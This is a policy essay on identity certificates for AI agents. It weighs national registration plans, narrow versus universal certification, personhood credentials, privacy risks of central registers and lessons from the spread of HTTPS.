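China may go furthest. Biometric Update, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the country's first national standard on connecting agents includes a single framework for managing all agents' identities. It is unclear from the article whether the standard is compulsory. Some Chinese national standards are recommendations that bind companies only if a law, regulation or contract refers to them.

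Estonia has scaled back its plan since the summer. In June the prime minister, Kristen Michal, proposed official codes for agents that act for people or companies. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) reports that the owner could let an agent view data but not change it, or make payments up to a set limit. Ilves (2026), a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, writes in the personal essay *Built for Delegation* that the plan gives agents neither rights nor legal personhood, in reply to a Bloomberg headline that said Estonia would give bots legal rights. The plan extends the system Estonians already use to act on each other's behalf.

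By October the draft bill no longer let companies register agents and limited each person to one, according to UA.News' *Estonia criticizes bill on registering AI agents*. A central database would show whom each agent acts for, so that a tax office could tell a person's actions from their software's. Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of objections. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that registered agents also need authentication and signatures as strong as those of Estonian identity cards. This is a serious gap, because without them any program could use a registered agent's code. No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline, but the government still planned to send it to parliament in early November.

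### Everywhere, only for high stakes, or not at all

Companies that sell identity systems make some of the broadest demands. SpruceID told NIST in its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) that all agents performing workloads must have a unique identifier. The biometrics company Idemia argues in a paper quoted by Biometric Update that an agent working without a person present must be "provably bound to a verified human" or a legal entity. Both companies would gain customers from such rules.

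NIST's staff, who have no product to sell, agree about identifiers. Their August 2026 blog post, *Back to the Future*, says each agent needs its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. If people share their passwords with agents, nobody can later establish who did what. But the post offers security advice and doesn't propose a law.

The best argument for certifying nearly every agent is that a missing certificate would then mean something. Suppose 1,000 agents contact Beacon, 20 of them are fraudulent, and none of those 20 has a certificate. If only 10% of the 980 honest agents have one, 882 honest agents and 20 fraudulent ones arrive without:

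20 / (882 + 20) = 2.2%

Beacon would learn almost nothing from the missing certificate. If 99% of the honest agents have one, only about 10 arrive without:

20 / (10 + 20) = 67%

Beacon could then reasonably refuse every agent without a certificate. But the argument works only if fraudsters can't get certificates, and the fraudster at acme-billing.example got one easily.

Chan and colleagues recommend a narrower rule. Their IDs attach to a single conversation, but their reasoning applies to birth certificates too. They suggest governments could require banks to obtain an ID before an agent transfers a large sum, and they think medical uses are also important enough to justify IDs. They think universal requirements might not be worthwhile, because IDs have drawbacks and risks and nobody yet knows their wider effects. Agents without IDs should still be able to use services, but a service could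 slow them to human speed and give agents with IDs extra privileges.

Faster access could be a strong incentive to carry a certificate. Suppose Beacon's online catalogue has 10,000 pages, and Beacon lets certified agents open ten pages a second and everyone else one page every ten seconds. A certified agent can read the whole catalogue in about 17 minutes, while an uncertified one needs almost 28 hours. A customer who wants to see three pages will barely notice the limit.

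A threshold for payments is harder to design because people can split them. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and Congress made it a crime to split a payment to avoid the report. A rule for agents would need a similar ban, or a running total for each payer.

The strongest objections come from civil-liberties groups, which developed them in disputes over related proposals. In 2023 Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let websites request signed evidence that a visitor's device and software were genuine. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argued that people should control what information their computers send to websites, and that sites could use the evidence to shut out anyone with unapproved software. Google dropped the proposal within months. In 2025 the EFF, the American Civil Liberties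 Union and many other organisations and experts signed the "No Phone Home" statement, which opposes digital identity systems that let authorities track where and when people use their IDs.

The privacy risks are greater with agents because a personal agent may hold information about its owner's illnesses, travel plans and relationships. A certificate that only names a responsible party reveals none of this. But if an issuer had to approve each agent as safe, it would need to examine the agent's instructions and notes, and would learn much of that information. In a country without independent courts, the government could use such an issuer to watch its critics.

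Even if a certificate contained only a name, requiring every agent to carry one would leave people who run their own agents with less privacy than customers of large platforms. If Lena uses the travel company's booking agent, the certificate names the company. If she runs her own agent at home, she is the responsible party, and every website the agent visits could receive her name or a domain that leads to it.

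One compromise would be to certify the agents of companies and governments and exempt personal ones. Companies already have to appear in public registers, while private citizens don't have to identify themselves in every shop. If somebody used a personal agent to commit a crime, a court could order the platform to identify that person. The fraudster could claim that its agent was personal, but Beacon has no reason to pay a business invoice from a private person's agent.

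### Can a service tell an agent from a person?

A rule that agents must show certificates is hard to enforce if an agent can pass as a person. A company can easily recognise an agent that uses its official programming interface, and can demand a certificate there. But an agent can also use the ordinary website, moving the mouse and typing as a person would. NIST warns that companies may struggle to distinguish consumers' agents from human customers, especially when customers have given the agents their passwords.

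Chan and colleagues suggest using tests like CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots, and asking for an ID from anyone who fails. They regard this as a temporary measure, and it is already much weaker. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich reported software that solved all the image puzzles they tried from a widely used Google system.

Mistaking people for agents would harm them. If a website has a million human visitors a month and its test misclassifies 1% of them as agents, it will ask 10,000 people each month for a certificate they can't have. Blind visitors and others who rely on assistive software would probably be overrepresented among them, because that software can make them look like bots.

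*Personhood credentials* would approach the problem from the other side, by letting people prove that they are human. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues set out the idea in a 2024 paper, and it works roughly like this:

1. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that Lena is a real person who doesn't already have a credential from it, and gives her one.
2. When Lena joins an online marketplace, her phone proves that she has a valid credential without revealing which one. It also creates a pseudonym that she uses only there.
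3. On her next visit the phone produces the same pseudonym, so the marketplace recognises her. A newspaper's website receives a different one, and the two sites can't use the pseudonyms to discover that they have the same visitor.

This resembles the once-in-a-lifetime identifier that Friedman and Resnick proposed for traders. It would also fix a weakness in Beacon's speed limit. A scraper that spreads its visits over 100 network addresses can open ten pages a second in total, as fast as a certified agent. If Beacon applied the limit to each person instead of each address, the scraper's owner would need credentials from 100 people to reach that speed.

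However, the credential shows that a person obtained it, not that a person is using the website now. Lena could let her agent use her phone's credential, and Beacon couldn't tell. Personhood credentials can still limit how many agents one person uses under separate names, but the limit is looser if there are several issuers. If five issuers each allow one credential per person, Lena could collect five. A single issuer would close this gap but could also exclude someone from much of the internet.

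The World Bank estimated that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity in 2021. If issuers relied on passports or national identity cards, these people could not get a personhood credential or a certificate for an agent, and websites would treat them as suspicious bots.

For large payments, a bank can avoid the detection problem by requiring every transfer above a certain amount to come with either a person's approval, confirmed on their phone, or an agent's certificate and proof of its authority. Because the rule depends on the size of the transfer, the bank doesn't have to guess who is typing. European banks already have to confirm many online payments with two independent checks, such as a password and a phone. This is probably the strongest practical argument for Chan and colleagues' focus on high stakes, since a newspaper or shop could hardly ask for such approval every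 time somebody opened a page.

### Would a strict rule drive agents into hiding?

If an airline refuses uncertified agents, Lena can give her agent her password instead of getting it a certificate, and the airline will see only Lena. This could be worse than having no rule, because the airline would no longer recognise an agent that used to identify itself.

Suppose 1,000 agents visit the airline's website each day. At first, 300 have certificates, 500 identify themselves as agents without one, and 200 log in as customers. The airline then bans uncertified agents. If 200 of the 500 get certificates and the other 300 switch to customers' passwords, the totals change like this:

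| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 300 | 500 |
| Open about being agents, but uncertified | 500 | 0 |
| Posing as customers | 200 | 500 |

The airline can now trace 200 more agents, but it has 300 more that it can't see. These numbers are invented, and the true balance would depend on how easy it was to get a certificate. NIST likewise says that consumers will continue to share their passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one. Many developers already run agents on their own computers under their personal accounts because it is convenient. This keeps the agents hidden, and a strict rule would lead more people to do it.

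South Korea's experience with identity checks for people supports this concern. From 2007 the country required large websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted. In 2009 YouTube turned off uploads and comments on its Korean version instead of complying, but Koreans could get around this by choosing another country in their settings. The Constitutional Court struck down the law in 2012. It found no clear sign that illegal posts had fallen much, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites. In 2011 hackers had stolen the personal details of about 35 million users from a Korean internet company, which illustrated the danger of making websites collect such details.

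The comparison is weaker for business agents. A Korean who criticised a politician had good reason to stay anonymous, but a company like Acme has little to gain from anonymity because it wants Beacon to know who is ordering the bolts. Requiring certificates for invoices and purchase orders should therefore drive away few honest businesses. A certificate requirement would put more pressure on personal agents, and on agents that collect data from websites whose owners would rather keep them out.

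### What certificates cost small developers

The fees needn't be high. A domain costs around $10 a year, and anyone can create a basic DNSid record without paying an issuer. Checking a company's legal identity costs more, but the larger obstacle for many open-source projects is that they have no company to check. Some are the work of a few volunteers in different countries. Under DNSid, the responsible party is whoever registers an agent, which would normally be the person or firm that runs the software, not the volunteers who wrote it. A law that made developers certify their software would put the burden on the volunteers, even though they can't control what strangers do with it.

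The technical work is harder for people who run agents themselves. Chan and colleagues sketch a version of their scheme for this case:

1. The user opens an account with a certificate authority.
2. The software that runs the agent logs in to this account and requests an identifier for each new conversation.
3. Whenever the agent produces something for an outsider, the software sends a hash of it to the authority.
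4. The authority signs the hash together with the identifier.
5. The software sends the outsider the output, the identifier and the signature.

The authority doesn't have to read the agent's output, but the agent can't work without the authority. If each signature takes a tenth of a second, a task with 200 signed messages takes 20 seconds longer. If the authority's server fails, the agents that depend on it can't prove their identity.

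The authority also has to make sure that the text came from an AI system and not from a person who wants a useful signature. Chan and colleagues suggest that it could accept only approved software. They recognise that users then couldn't modify their software freely, and that slow approval might keep them on outdated versions. For open-source developers this could be a much bigger problem than any fee, because many of them use open-source software so that they can change the code.

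Small developers might lose customers even without a formal ban. Anyone can publish a model under a false name with inaccurate documentation, so Chan and colleagues expect verifiers to prefer well-known systems. That preference is sensible for each verifier, but if many verifiers share it, it would be hard for a good new system to build a reputation.

Adoption is also hard to start, because services won't demand IDs while hardly any software can produce them, and developers won't add the feature while hardly any service asks for it. Chan and colleagues propose starting with mild incentives for large companies, which can afford to develop tools that others could later use. They also want the first requirements to be minimal, partly because a signature fails if anyone edits the text.

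### What the checks reveal

A certificate can hide Lena's name and still reveal a lot about her, because every check leaves a record. Suppose her personal agent has a code in a central register like the one Estonia plans, and each service looks up the code before dealing with the agent. A cancer clinic looks it up at 8:10, a pharmacy at 8:25 and a life insurer at 8:40. The register's operator never sees any medical data, but can make a good guess that she has cancer. Let's Encrypt shut down its live status service for web certificates largely because of this kind of risk.

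Removing Lena's name from the register's records might not protect her. In 2013 de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied 15 months of phone location records for 1.5 million people. Four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. A record of which services an agent contacted, and when, could be just as distinctive. Someone who knew about a few of Lena's bookings could use them to find her code and then read the rest of her records.

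Chan and colleagues identify two other risks to a user's privacy. A public incident report may contain times and details that point to one person. A platform may also keep a list that links each ID to a customer's account, and thieves could steal that list. Selective disclosure, which shows different verifiers different parts of a record, limits what each one learns at first, but nothing prevents a verifier from passing the information on.

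Checking a certificate leaks less information if the verifier doesn't have to contact the issuer about a particular agent. The downloaded status lists, stapled statuses and hourly credentials described earlier can all make that contact unnecessary. A law that made certificates mandatory could require methods like these and forbid registers to record individual checks.

Protecting Lena from the services themselves is harder. If her agent shows every website the same identifier, the websites can compare records and work out what she did all week. Her agent could use a different identifier for each website, but then a shop couldn't learn that the agent had cheated ten others. Public lifecycle logs involve the same trade-off. Acme's customers benefit from a public history of its billing agent, but a public history of Lena's agent mostly benefits people who are curious about her. This supports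 having different rules for company and personal agents.

### How HTTPS became normal

Supporters of voluntary certificates can point to HTTPS, the encrypted way to load a web page, which requires a web certificate. Chan and colleagues observe that HTTPS became the norm without a central authority enforcing it, because people learned of its benefits and browser makers, search engines and others promoted it. According to Google, HTTPS accounted for 30% to 45% of page visits in its Chrome browser in 2015 and 95% to 99% around 2020.

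The move to HTTPS was only partly voluntary. In 2014 Google began to rank HTTPS sites slightly higher in its search results. In 2015 the American government ordered federal agencies to move their public websites to HTTPS by the end of 2016. Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015 with free certificates that a website's software could install and renew automatically. Other website owners could still refuse, but in 2017 Chrome started to warn about unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, and from July 2018 it marked every unencrypted site as "Not secure".

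Website owners could get free, automatic certificates before browsers introduced their harshest warnings, so they had a cheap way to comply. This is encouraging for agent certificates, because large platforms could also issue them automatically, and payment companies could later push for their use, as browsers did.

But HTTPS was a much easier case in other ways. A browser can always detect when a website lacks encryption, because a website can't hide that it is a website. Agent certificates instead require the visitor to identify itself to the website. A closer but less famous precedent dates from the 1990s, when browsers first allowed visitors to present their own certificates. Few public websites ever asked for them, and passwords remained the normal way to log in.

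HTTPS also protected customers' passwords and card numbers from eavesdroppers, which website owners wanted. Owners didn't have to reveal who they were, because a basic web certificate shows only control of a domain. An agent's certificate, however, names somebody who must answer for the agent. Careless companies will not welcome that, though careful ones may. Only a few companies make the popular browsers, so they could change how websites operated by acting together. There are far more services that agents visit, and each loses business if it turns away agents without certificates before its competitors do.

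Fraudsters adopted HTTPS along with everyone else. By the end of 2020, about 84% of phishing sites used it, according to figures published by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association. If a similar share of the fraudulent agents in the example of 1,000 obtained certificates, 17 of the 20 would have one. If 99% of the honest agents had one too, only about 13 agents would lack a certificate, and three of those would be fraudulent. The other 17 fraudulent agents would pass Beacon's check.
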